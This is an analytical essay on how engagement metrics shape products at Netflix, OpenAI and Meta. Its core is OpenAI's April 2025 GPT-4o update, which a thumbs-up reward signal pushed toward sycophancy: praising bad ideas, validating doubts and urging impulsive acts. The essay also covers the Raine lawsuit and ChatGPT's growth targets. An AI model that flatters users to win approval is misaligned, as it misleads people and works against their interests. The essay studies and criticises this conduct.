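Netflix, the video subscription service, announced in April 2024 that it had added 9.3 million subscribers in three months, and that from 2025 it would stop publishing the quarterly count. It would also drop average revenue per member. In its early days, it told shareholders, it had little revenue or profit, so membership growth was a good sign of its potential. Now it was very profitable and also earned money from advertising and "extra members", as CBS News' *Netflix to stop reporting quarterly subscriber numbers in 2025* reported. (Extra members are people outside a household whom a subscriber can add for a fee.)

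Netflix named revenue and operating margin, the share of revenue left after operating costs, as its main financial measures. It called time spent its "best proxy for customer satisfaction", according to TheWrap's *Netflix to Stop Reporting Subscriber Numbers in 2025*. BetaNews' *Netflix says it will no longer share details of subscriber numbers* (2024) reported that Netflix also promised to announce major subscriber milestones.

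Netflix's decision shocked the market despite record revenue and a strong outlook, according to Hetzner (2024) in *Netflix shocks market with plan to stop reporting subscribers*. He pointed out that Netflix would stop reporting the count once growth from a crackdown on password sharing was over. When two households share a password and Netflix makes the second one pay, it gains a subscriber although nobody watches more or likes the service better, and that kind of growth runs out. Netflix thus had a self-interested reason to stop publishing the number, but also a good one, because the number had become a poorer guide to how the business was doing.

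Netflix co-chief executive Ted Sarandos told analysts that engagement was the best single indicator of satisfaction and that happy members watch more and stay longer, according to Insider Monkey's *Netflix, Inc. (NASDAQ:NFLX) Q1 2024 Earnings Call Transcript*. That may well be true, but Goodhart's law applies to viewing too. If Netflix started the next episode automatically, for example, people would probably watch more whether or not they became happier with the service. Subscribers on plans without ads pay the same fee however much they watch, so extra viewing helps Netflix mainly if it helps keep them subscribed. On plans with ads, extra viewing can also bring in advertising money, as it does at YouTube.

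Netflix already published a twice-yearly viewing report that covered about 99% of what people watched. Without a regular subscriber count, though, investors can't reliably work out viewing per member. An occasional subscriber milestone lets them calculate it only for that moment. If total hours rise by 5%, Netflix may have 5% more members watching as much as before, or the same members may be watching more. By Netflix's own reasoning, only the second would be a sign of greater satisfaction.

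There is no sign that the new reporting changed what Netflix recommends or produces. Unlike YouTube, which had changed the quantity its software maximized, Netflix changed what it published. It must still count its subscribers to announce milestones, so its managers can set targets for a number that investors no longer see every quarter.

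## The flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI changed what it trained ChatGPT to maximize, much as YouTube had done with its recommender in 2012. The new version told people they were geniuses. When one user jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, it replied that the idea "has potential". Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report these examples in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

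OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after completing its release. The company published a short explanation that week, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and a longer one on May 2, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company wrote that besides flattering people, the update had validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Researchers call this sycophancy, an assistant's tendency to please the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests.

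### A reward for thumbs-up

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model. To update it, OpenAI's engineers tested many small changes separately, then trained a single new model that combined the promising ones. The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory (details that ChatGPT saves from earlier conversations) and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself.

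OpenAI scores the model's answers in post-training with several reward signals, and the weight of each affects how the model behaves. The April update added a signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check".

OpenAI did not disclose the weights, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the model writes two answers about the cereal cafe. The honest answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.4 on the thumbs signal, while the flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the thumbs signal has 15% of the weight, the honest answer scores higher overall, 0.74 to 0.65. At 30%, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.69 to 0.68, and training starts to push the model toward flattery. Two changes that each moved 15% of the weight to signals like this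 one would look harmless when tested separately but favor flattery when combined.

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But people rate an answer right after reading it, so they may approve of one that praises a bad business plan and only discover the problem when the business fails. In its first explanation, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. According to the Times's sources, staff who examined the update also found that they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked.

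OpenAI's diagnosis is still somewhat tentative. The company called it an early assessment and wrote that each change "may have played a part". It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect. The rollback doesn't show how much the thumbs signal contributed, because it removed all the changes at once.

### From good scores to release

Nick Turley, who became head of ChatGPT in 2025, told the Times that OpenAI hired an audience measurement firm in early 2023 to track how often people used ChatGPT. Some colleagues asked why it would matter whether people used it. By April 2025, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the rate at which people returned daily or weekly had become an important measure.

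Engineers built many candidates for the April update and kept a handful that scored well on tests of intelligence and safety. OpenAI runs such tests offline, on prepared questions rather than live users. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users. No launch test tracked sycophancy, although the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave, already discouraged it. Anthropic, a competitor, had developed a sycophancy test in 2022.

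OpenAI then ran an A/B test on a small number of users. In these tests, it looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, preferences between two answers shown side by side, and "usage patterns". OpenAI wrote only that the people who tried the new model seemed to like it. The Times, citing four employees, reported that people liked the answers of one candidate, which staff called HH, better and "were more likely to come back to it daily". This doesn't establish that people had longer conversations, and the employees gave no figure for the gain.

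OpenAI had trained the model to earn thumbs-ups, so more thumbs-ups in the A/B test would show that the training had worked but would be weak evidence that the answers were better. Daily return was a more independent measure, and it favored the same version.

Expert testers also tried the model by hand, in what OpenAI calls a "vibe check". OpenAI says some testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. However, a member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, told the Times that HH had been too eager to keep the conversation going and to validate the user. Three employees said the team had opened a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. If these employees are right, the warning was considerably more specific than OpenAI's account suggests. Some of the Times's sources were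 anonymous, but OpenAI had an obvious reason to describe the warning as vague.

The update had good test results, but expert testers were uneasy about it. OpenAI launched it "due to the positive signals from the users who tried out the model", and later called this the wrong decision. Users' reactions were therefore a launch criterion, and OpenAI gave them more weight than the experts' doubts. It is less clear how much usage mattered. People both preferred the update and returned to it more, so nobody outside the company can tell whether OpenAI would have launched a version that people liked equally well but did not return to more often.

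OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. Sam Altman, its chief executive, announced that the update had improved "both intelligence and personality". By Sunday the company had seen enough complaints and internal data to change its mind. That night it edited the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation, to reduce the flattery quickly. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

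Accounts differ on which version OpenAI restored when it rolled back the April update. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, names one from November 2024. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, writing in the Times, name one from late March 2025, called GG, which OpenAI kept because it did not want to lose gains in math, science and coding. Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and by the Times's account GG was one of them. If the Times is right, the rollback made ChatGPT less flattering but did not fully solve the problem. The reward added in April also can't explain flattery already present in March.

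### The Raine lawsuit

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide on April 11, 2025, after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI and Altman that August. The April 25 update came two weeks after his death, so it can't have contributed. The lawsuit concerns GPT-4o as OpenAI designed it from its launch in May 2024.

Edelson PC, the family's law firm, alleges in the *First Amended Complaint* that OpenAI designed the model to deepen dependency and lengthen sessions. The firm cites the memory feature, which was on by default, expressions of empathy, flattery, and replies that invited another message. Adam's use grew from under an hour a day in December 2024 to 3.7 hours by March 2025, according to the complaint. As evidence of flattery, the lawyers quote OpenAI's admission that GPT-4o had become "overly supportive but disingenuous", but OpenAI was describing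 the later update. Altman's remark about the last couple of updates is more relevant, since Adam probably used the March version in his final weeks.

The lawyers' main evidence about engagement is a change in OpenAI's rules. In May 2024, five days before the launch, OpenAI replaced guidelines that called for refusing self-harm content with a rule that ChatGPT should not "change or quit the conversation" when users discuss mental health. The lawyers present this as choosing engagement over safety. But the old guideline, as quoted in the complaint, covered only content that promotes, encourages or depicts self-harm, not every discussion of suicide. Under the new rule, ChatGPT was also supposed to encourage people to seek support and give them crisis resources. The rule's text doesn't show whether OpenAI wanted longer sessions or thought that a flat refusal would leave a person in crisis worse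 off.

Edelson PC also connects the design to investors. The firm alleges that OpenAI's executives knew that features encouraging emotional attachment would endanger vulnerable users but launched GPT-4o anyway, and that the company's valuation rose from $86 billion to $300 billion in under a year. Jay Edelson, the family's attorney, told Fortune (2025) that he expected to prove to a jury that rushing the launch had raised the valuation by hundreds of billions of dollars. The defendants include up to ten unnamed investors, who allegedly pressed OpenAI to release the model early.

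This part of the complaint is weak evidence that investors influenced ChatGPT's behavior. A valuation can rise after a launch for many reasons, including revenue and the models' abilities. The alleged pressure concerned the launch date and the time for safety testing, not how often people returned or how long they stayed. The lawyers had not yet identified any of the investors. They also attribute the launch date to competition, alleging that Altman moved it forward to come one day before a Google event.

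OpenAI answered in court on November 25, 2025. It called the death a tragedy but said that ChatGPT had not caused it, that Adam had shown risk factors for years before he used the product, and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). It also argued that he had misused ChatGPT and broken its terms of service, which prohibit asking for advice about suicide, as TechSpot reported. None of these defenses depends on whether OpenAI designed the model for engagement. Edelson called the filing "disturbing" and said Adam had used ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act", according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025).

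In February 2026 the Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) grouped the case with eleven others and paused them all until a trial judge took over. OpenAI had supported the grouping, which the Raines opposed. By December 1 the group had grown to 33 lawsuits before Judge Ethan Schulman, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). A central dispute is whether ChatGPT is a product, as the families argue, or a service, which would shield OpenAI from the stricter standards of product liability law. The allegations about engagement remain unproven. If the cases continue, the families' lawyers may obtain planning documents and launch records, as lawyers did in the cases against Meta.

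### Feedback, usage and investors

OpenAI has confirmed that it used people's thumbs clicks to train the model and their usage patterns in the launch test. There is no comparable evidence that it trained the model directly on whether people came back. A thumbs-up rates a single answer and is not a usage metric, but people also came back more often to the version trained on thumbs-ups.

There is also no direct evidence that investors' expectations led OpenAI to add the thumbs signal or launch HH. Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that the company was under enormous pressure to justify its valuation and raise billions of dollars, and that success partly meant getting more people to use and pay for ChatGPT. That makes a motive plausible, but none of the employees they quote gave investors as the reason for either decision. Turley's team had its own reason to watch return rates, which help show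 whether people find a product worth using. OpenAI was also competing with Google. And the company withdrew HH within days even though testers had returned to it more often, which suggests that daily use did not always come first, although public ridicule had by then made the update hard to keep.

Hannah Wong, an OpenAI spokesperson, told the Times that the company also looks at how many people come back, since a return visit is a sign that they find ChatGPT useful. HH is a counterexample, because people came back to it more often and OpenAI itself concluded that it was worse for them.

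### What OpenAI promised to change

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to let behavior problems, including those of personality, block a launch even when the A/B results looked good. It also said it would give more weight to hands-on testing, sometimes let volunteers try a model before release, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. In its first explanation, it had also promised to let users choose among default personalities and to give more weight to long-term user satisfaction.

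OpenAI has kept its promise about personalities, and by November 2025 users could choose among styles such as "candid", "quirky" and "friendly". GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. Stanford psychiatrists and the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media found it better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health issues, though it still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. These results are encouraging, but they don't prove that OpenAI changed how it approves launches.

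The Raine complaint contains some evidence of better offline testing. It quotes OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5, which describes tests with several rounds of conversation. GPT-4o had scored 100% on a single-question test about self-harm instructions, but scored 73.5% under the new method. The test did not measure sycophancy.

OpenAI has also made ChatGPT suggest breaks, which could reduce usage. Its safety researchers had worked with MIT on a study, published in March 2025, in which the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. The researchers suggested nudging people in very long sessions to take a break. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, some colleagues thought the study was too small and not rigorous enough, and OpenAI didn't act on the idea until months later, after reports of severe harm. The colleagues' stated objection was to the quality of the research,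 so the delay isn't evidence that OpenAI was protecting its usage figures.

Outsiders can't easily check whether poor behavior now blocks launches, because they rarely hear about versions a company decides not to release. The promise about long-term satisfaction is also ambiguous, because OpenAI did not explain how it would measure satisfaction. It could ask people weeks later whether an answer had helped them, or count how many of them were still using ChatGPT. The second method would bring retention into training and might well have favored HH.

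OpenAI scheduled GPT-4o's retirement for February 13, 2026. By the company's count, 0.1% of ChatGPT users still used the model every day. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in Fortune that some of them protested, partly because they found its replacement cold.

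## ChatGPT and the goal of a billion weekly users

When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with the less flattering GPT-5 in August 2025, it had about 700 million weekly users and was trying to reach a billion by the end of the year. It reached that goal seven months late. In the meantime, it made ChatGPT warmer again, told investors that the warmth had helped, and announced and then dropped a plan to allow erotica. In December 2026, its president told employees that the number of users was no longer its most important metric.

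### Return visits instead of minutes

In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 4, 2025), OpenAI wrote that it cared less about time spent or clicks than about whether people left having done what they came for. It said that less time in the product was often "a sign it worked". But it also paid attention to whether people returned daily, weekly or monthly, which it took as a sign of usefulness. It hoped that people it had helped would subscribe "for the long haul".

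These preferences are believable for a company that sells subscriptions. As the Chinese business site 虎嗅网 points out in *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026), a subscriber who pays $20 a month brings in no extra money by talking to ChatGPT for longer each day, and may cost more to serve. If the subscriber cancels, OpenAI loses the whole $20. OpenAI therefore had a good financial reason to want subscribers to come back, but little reason to want them to stay longer.

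Return visits can still be a bad target, as the April update showed. OpenAI could keep its promise about time spent and still produce an assistant that people return to because it flatters them.

### Code orange

After GPT-5 launched, some users complained that it was a smaller improvement than they had expected and that it had a colder personality than GPT-4o, and ChatGPT's growth began to slow, according to The Information. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that some users felt they had lost a friend.

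In October, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all employees. Hill and Valentino-DeVries attribute their account of the message to four employees with access to OpenAI's internal chat. Turley wrote that the company faced the greatest competitive pressure it had ever seen, and that the new, safer version of the chatbot wasn't connecting with users. He linked to a memo whose goals included 5% growth in daily active users by the end of the year.

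This is good evidence of an internal usage target, with a number and a deadline. In the same message, Turley named the model's failure to connect with people as a problem, which links the target to the assistant's behavior. But the reporters don't describe any instruction to make the model warmer, and the pressure Turley cited came from competitors rather than investors.

The 5% goal looks modest next to the goal of a billion weekly users. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users in October, so it would have needed 25% more in under three months. OpenAI may have expected most of the new weekly users to use ChatGPT only occasionally. More likely, its managers had already stopped believing they would meet the deadline.

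### Minutes and erotica

In mid-October, Altman announced that the company had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and could relax some of its restrictions. He said ChatGPT could be friendlier again and verified adults would be able to use it for erotica.

Two months earlier, an interviewer, Cleo Abram, had asked Altman to name a decision that was best for the world but not for winning. He replied that many things "could really juice growth or revenue" but would conflict with OpenAI's aims, and gave the example that the company had not put a "sex bot avatar" in ChatGPT. Abram Brown, a columnist for The Information, recalled the exchange after the October announcement. Brown guessed that Altman wanted a quick boost to subscriptions and engagement before an eventual stock-market listing, and predicted that the company would reverse itself once politicians objected.

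Brown was speculating about motive. Altman's remark is more useful because it suggests that he thought sexual content would raise usage. The two cases differ, though, since an avatar designed as a sexual companion would probably bring people back more often than permission to write an erotic story would.

The following month, OpenAI acknowledged on calls with investors that time spent in the app had declined slightly after it began restricting content in August, according to BGR's *ChatGPT Will Support Adult Content In December*, which relays a report by The Information. The restrictions included parental controls and limits on teenagers' discussion of topics such as suicide and sexual content. These calls came within about three months of OpenAI writing that less time spent was often a good sign.

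It's hard to say what caused the decline. GPT-5 also came out in August, and its colder tone could have shortened conversations without any new restrictions. If the figure was an average per user, growth alone could have lowered it. For example, if 700 million people use ChatGPT for 20 minutes a day and 100 million newcomers use it for 10, the average drops from 20 minutes to 18.75, or about 6%, even though nobody has cut back.

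The calls can't have prompted the plan for adult content, because Altman had announced it about a month earlier. OpenAI may have seen the decline in its own data by then. BGR suggests that looser rules might be important for keeping users from switching to rivals, but gives no evidence that OpenAI chose them for that reason.

OpenAI's forecasts required many more users. In July 2025, 35 million people, about 5% of weekly users, paid for one of its two main personal plans. The company expected to have at least 220 million subscribers among 2.6 billion weekly users by 2030.

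### Code red

On December 1 Altman raised the alert level to "code red". He told employees it was "a critical time for ChatGPT" and that OpenAI would delay other projects, including advertising, to improve its main product, Fortune (2025) reported. He wanted ChatGPT to respond faster, be more reliable and personalized, and answer a wider range of questions, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). Altman also promised that a new reasoning model, which beat Google's Gemini 3 in internal tests, would arrive the following week, Fortune reported.

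OpenAI had declared a code red before, although outsiders saw this one as a sign of panic. Its chief research officer, Mark Chen, explained in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Has Declared ‘Code Red’ Multiple Times, Executive Says* (2025) that leaders declare a code red when they want employees to drop lower-priority tasks and concentrate on one goal. This one came two weeks after Google released a model that outperformed OpenAI's best on several measures.

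The code red reflects well on OpenAI because Altman asked mostly for changes that would make ChatGPT more useful, when the company could have sought more visits by sending more notifications. Personalization is the exception, since it could mean either remembering a user's allergies or learning which compliments that user likes. The delay to advertising also suggests that, for the moment, OpenAI was willing to give up revenue to protect its position with users.

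### What investors heard about warmth

By then OpenAI had begun to change ChatGPT's personality. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that in developing GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, the company took into account feedback from users who preferred GPT-4o's "conversational style and warmth". Users could also adjust the assistant's warmth and enthusiasm.

On January 18, 2026, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, wrote in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* that weekly and daily users both continued to reach all-time highs (Friar, 2026). She described a "flywheel" in which computing power produces stronger models, which attract more users, who bring in revenue that pays for more computing power. Annualized revenue had grown from $2 billion in 2023 to $6 billion in 2024 and more than $20 billion in 2025. She added that as AI moved "from novelty to habit", use would become deeper and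 more persistent, which would make the business more predictable.

Friar gave no number for either user count, and a growing product can easily set records. ChatGPT had just missed its goal of a billion weekly users, and it could keep missing it while setting a record every week. A record number of daily users is consistent with meeting the 5% goal from October, but nobody outside the company can check without the figures.

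In early 2026, OpenAI's executives privately told investors that ChatGPT's growth had picked up again thanks to GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which had a warmer personality and did better on workplace tasks, The Information reported. ChatGPT had 910 million weekly users at the time, and the executives now expected 2.75 billion by 2030.

This episode ties ChatGPT's manner to a figure for investors more directly than any other in its history, because OpenAI's leaders credited a change of personality with raising the number. OpenAI also had other reasons to make the change, since users were complaining and a rival was gaining on it, so the episode does not show that investors asked for it. The leaders' explanation was also convenient for OpenAI, which could tell investors that it had found and fixed the cause of the slowdown.

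User counts also don't show how much the warmth contributed. The new models were warmer and better at work tasks, and people may have returned for either reason. OpenAI could separate the two effects with an A/B test in which only the tone differed, but it has not published one.

Warmth is also different from sycophancy. A friendly assistant can still tell the owner of a soggy-cereal cafe that the business will fail. The risk is that a team that sees usage rise with warmth will keep adding more, when some of what users experience as warmth may be agreement. Letting users set the tone reduces this risk only for those who change the setting.

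In February Altman told employees that ChatGPT was growing by more than 10% a month again, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT is growing again, plans new model this week*. If he meant weekly users, the growth didn't last. At 10% a month, a service with 900 million users in February would have passed a billion by the end of March.

### Advertising and the former staff

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in early 2026. Altman had called ads a "last resort" two years before, as Tangermann recalled in *Another OpenAI Researcher Just Quit in Disgust*, but Altman now defended them as a way to offer AI to people who couldn't afford a subscription. Friar wrote in her January post that relevant options have real value when people are close to a decision, if the options are clearly labeled and useful. OpenAI promised to keep ads clearly separate from the chatbot's own content.

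Zoë Hitzig, an OpenAI researcher, resigned over the ads on February 9 after two years of working on safety policies and on how the company built and priced its models. In a New York Times essay, she wrote that people had told ChatGPT about their medical fears, their relationships and their beliefs about God partly because they thought it had no ulterior agenda. She expected the first ads to follow OpenAI's principles but worried about later ones, because the company was building "an economic engine that creates strong incentives to override its own rules", as quoted in SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads* (2026).

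She compared OpenAI with Facebook, which had promised its users control over their data and a vote on its policies, then gradually abandoned those promises. She didn't object to advertising as such. As alternatives, she suggested using profits from business customers to pay for free access, giving an independent body real power over the use of data, or putting the data in a trust with a legal duty to users.

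The Decoder's *OpenAI researcher quit over ads because she doesn't trust her former employer* summarizes a stronger charge from her essay, that OpenAI was already optimizing for user engagement and had made the chatbot more flattering despite internal warnings. This can be reconciled with the August 2025 post, because OpenAI denied only that it judged success by minutes and clicks. The company had said openly that it watched return visits, which could count as engagement, and Turley had set a target for daily users.

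Gretchen Krueger, who had worked on policy research at OpenAI, raised a similar concern. She told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that training chatbots to engage people and keep them coming back carried risks, and that some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". She had first warned OpenAI in about 2020, before ChatGPT existed, when its models powered a companion app. In these accounts, neither Krueger nor Hitzig identified a usage metric that OpenAI had used as a training signal.

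Advertising gives OpenAI a reason to want longer conversations that it didn't have with a $20 subscription, because a free user who sends more messages creates more opportunities to show ads. Hitzig's point about incentives therefore doesn't depend on inside knowledge. Advertising revenue is still small. According to 虎嗅网, Friar put it at $3 billion a year in early December 2026, up from $2 billion less than a month before, but she was extrapolating from Cyber Monday, one of the biggest online shopping days in the United States.

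Even at that rate, ads would bring in less than $3 a year for each of the roughly 1.1 billion weekly users who don't pay. A $20 monthly subscription brings in $240 a year. For now, OpenAI gains far more by persuading one free user to subscribe than by keeping dozens of them chatting. That would change if it earned much more from each conversation.

### The plan that investors may have disliked

In March 2026, OpenAI dropped its plan for adult content after testing revealed problems, including difficulty removing references to bestiality and incest, according to Axios' *What OpenAI's erotica retreat really means*, which cites the Financial Times. In the same few days, the company closed its video app, Sora, and scaled back shopping inside ChatGPT.

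Gus Hurwitz, a law scholar at the University of Pennsylvania, told Axios he would look at it first as "a pure business decision". He said that, with a listing approaching, this was no time to "spook potential investors" with legal, regulatory or political uncertainty. Jessica Ji, an analyst at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, pointed instead to growing public pressure over child safety and mental health.

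If Hurwitz is right, investors' expectations led OpenAI to drop a feature that would probably have increased usage. Shareholders care about a company's growth, but they also bear the cost of lawsuits and new regulation, and by March families had already sued OpenAI over several deaths. But Hurwitz was interpreting the decision from outside the company, and the technical problems alone might have been enough to end the plan. Axios also saw a more general shift toward business customers, who want software that drafts documents and completes tasks and don't need an erotic chatbot.

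OpenAI published an updated Model Spec on the day it closed Sora. Its statement of purpose emphasized access to AI for health, science, education and work. Axios noted that the statement contained nothing resembling consumer entertainment.

### A billion, seven months late

In April, the Wall Street Journal reported that ChatGPT's growth had slowed significantly toward the end of 2025 and that many existing users were leaving. OpenAI had also missed its 2025 revenue target for ChatGPT and several monthly revenue targets in early 2026. Ynet News' *OpenAI misses growth targets as costs soar ahead of planned IPO*, which summarizes the report, adds that the lack of a billion-user announcement had worried investors.

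OpenAI wasn't publicly traded, but shares of SoftBank, a Japanese company that owned 13% of it, dropped 10% after the report. The missed revenue target probably mattered at least as much as the missed user target, since OpenAI had committed an estimated $600 billion to data centers and computing power. Friar had warned colleagues that OpenAI might struggle to pay for them if revenue didn't grow faster.

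In public she was more confident. "We feel like we're beating our plan at the highest level," she said in Bloomberg's *OpenAI CFO Sees ‘Vertical Wall of Demand’ for Products* (2026), but she declined to claim that the company had met every target.

On July 28, The Information reported, citing internal figures, that ChatGPT was close to a billion weekly users. Three days later, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT had passed that number. OpenAI had filed confidentially for a stock-market listing in early July, according to the South Korean report *출시 3년8개월만에…오픈AI, 활성이용자 10억명 달성* (문, 2026). A confidential filing lets a company begin the regulator's review before the public can read its prospectus. OpenAI was already considering delaying the listing until 2027 because some observers expected the market to value the company at less than $1 trillion.

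By September 29 the count was 1.2 billion, the Russian news agency ПРАЙМ reported in *Число еженедельных пользователей ChatGPT достигло 1,2 миллиарда человек* (2026).

| Date | Weekly users | Paying subscribers | Share paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | About 700 million | 35 million | 5% |
| October 2025 | 800 million | | |
| March 2026 | 900 million | 50 million | 5.6% |
| July 31, 2026 | More than 1 billion | | |
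| September 29, 2026 | 1.2 billion | | |
| Early December 2026 | 1.2 billion | 100 million | 8.3% |

(The July 2025 user count follows from the 5% share. The subscriber counts may not all cover the same plans.)

ChatGPT's weekly users rose by about 2% a month from February to the end of July, then by roughly 9% a month in August and September. OpenAI released the popular GPT-6 in September, which probably helped, but the growth could also have come from rivals' mistakes, new markets or students returning to school. The reported figure has not changed since, although rounding could hide several percentage points of growth.

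Investors can also learn little from these weekly totals about the departures the Journal reported, because new users can replace the ones who leave. OpenAI tracks how often people return, but outsiders would need its retention figures to see how many stay.

Subscriptions grew faster than users, and the share of users who pay is already close to the 8.5% implied by OpenAI's 2025 forecast for 2030. OpenAI appears to be ahead of schedule in turning users into paying customers, although it was late to its goal for weekly users.

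### A new "north star"

On December 3, 2026, the day after OpenAI announced 100 million paying users, its president, Greg Brockman, told employees to stop treating user numbers as the most important metric. According to a memo that Bloomberg had seen, cited in *OpenAI makes revenue its ‘north star’ ahead of its planned IPO* (Constantin, 2026), the new "north star" would be "time-discounted revenue". Employees were to consider how a project would affect revenue before pursuing it. Brockman called weekly users a "proxy" metric that would "require a second step to turn into revenue".

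Time-discounted revenue is the present value of the money a company expects to earn, as 凤凰网 explains in *OpenAI冲刺IPO* (2026). The higher the discount rate, the less later revenue is worth today. Suppose one project would bring in $100 million in six months and another $150 million in two years. At a discount rate of 10% a year, the slower project is worth more today, at about $124 million against $95 million, but at 50% the faster one is worth more, at about $82 million against $67 million. The published accounts of the memo give no rate, but Brockman evidently has a high one in mind, because he told staff that most projects should aim for about six months and that two years was "an eternity in AI".

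Brockman gave investors as one reason for the change, because OpenAI was going to become a public company and would face more scrutiny of its business metrics. He wrote that employees should accept pressure that made the company better managed, but not pressure that would "get in the way of the mission" (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Tells Staff Revenue Is Its New 'North Star' as IPO Nears*). This is unusually direct evidence that the prospect of investor scrutiny changed what a company told its staff to pursue, in this case by leading OpenAI to put less emphasis on a usage metric.

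The timing also suggests why. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* that run-rate revenue, which scales a recent short period up to a full year, was about $50 billion at the end of November. That was the same as two months before and roughly 20% below plan. OpenAI declined to tell her how it calculates the figure. Landymore (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* that the figure combines income from active subscriptions with a projection based on customers' recent usage.

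Business customers are a growing part of the total. OpenAI told Forlini that its run-rate revenue from them had doubled in the third quarter, and many of them pay by usage. According to 虎嗅网, Friar said at an event on the day of the memo that investors' second-largest concern, after trust, was how OpenAI would make money from its consumers.

It is too early to see any effect on ChatGPT's behavior. A team that has to justify its work by revenue has less reason to please free users who will never pay, so it could be less tempted to flatter them. It also has more reason to show ads and promote subscriptions, and with a six-month horizon it has little time to discover that either is driving people away. Brockman objected that weekly users are a poor proxy for revenue, and did not address whether they are a good proxy for how much ChatGPT helps people. OpenAI still plans to increase its weekly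 users, a person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg.

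## How Meta trains chatbots on signals of engagement

OpenAI confirmed that it had trained ChatGPT on thumbs-up clicks, but never published how much weight it gave the clicks or how much flattery they caused. Meta's engineers have published such numbers for Meta AI, the company's general assistant. They have also described a second project, for AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, in which higher engagement was the stated goal.

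### What investors hear about Meta AI

In October 2025 Meta told investors that more than a billion people used Meta AI each month, according to The Fly's *Meta says capital expenditures dollar growth will be notably larger in FY26*. On the same call, Meta (2025) said 3.5 billion people used at least one of its apps every day, so a large share of them had at least tried the assistant.

On later calls, Meta reported other measures of usage. It rebuilt the assistant around a new model, Muse Spark, in April 2026 and reported a double-digit increase in engagement, according to a machine-written summary from MarketBeat (2026). In July, Meta (2026) reported that 60% more people were using the assistant each day than before the rebuild. In October, Zuckerberg told analysts that average time per person on Meta AI had doubled since April, according to 东方财富网's *Muse点燃AI增长新叙事！Meta财报会* (2026), an abridged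 Chinese translation of the call.

These four figures each measure something different, and only the first is an actual count. If the average in October was per daily user, and Meta AI had kept the daily users it gained by July, total time on the assistant had more than tripled in about six months, but investors don't know the starting total. Zuckerberg chose to report time even though he had testified in February that Meta's teams should not have specific goals around it. He evidently expected investors to take longer use as good news, though a company can report a number without setting targets for it.

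Meta released Muse, a personal agent, in the United States and Canada in the late summer of 2026. By October 21, more than 10 million people had set it up and about 25% of them used it on any given day, according to Meta (2026), which implies roughly 2.5 million daily users. The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users* cited internal data from about three weeks earlier, when more than 3 million people gave Muse at least one prompt a week and more than 4 million used it in some way. Counting any use instead of only prompts makes the audience about a third larger, and Zuckerberg's 25% could be based on either definition.

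He also told analysts that for the earliest adopters, retention seemed to improve the longer they used Muse. Retention would improve even if nobody came to like Muse more. Suppose half of the first users never leave, and each of the others has a 50% chance of leaving each week. Then 75% of users stay through the first week, and 83% of those stay through the second, because many of the people likely to leave have already gone.

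Veiga (2026) reported in *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates* that Meta's shares rose 2.9% in after-hours trading that day. Revenue had also beaten forecasts, so we can infer little from the rise about how much investors cared about Muse.

### Why the engineers chose hearts

A Meta AI user can press and hold an answer and react to it with a heart. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) explain in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* how they trained the assistant to earn more hearts. They admit that choosing a signal to train on often begins with "vibes", and they list other signals a company could use, including whether the user continues the conversation or comes back the next day.

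Meta's engineers wanted a signal that was plentiful, easy to interpret and correlated with long-term satisfaction. They used retention as evidence of satisfaction, counting new users as retained if they were active between days 8 and 14 after their first day of use. The engineers then used logistic regression, a statistical method, to relate users' reactions on the first day to their odds of staying (the chance of staying divided by the chance of leaving). They adjusted for other differences between users, such as how many prompts they sent and how often they generated images that day.

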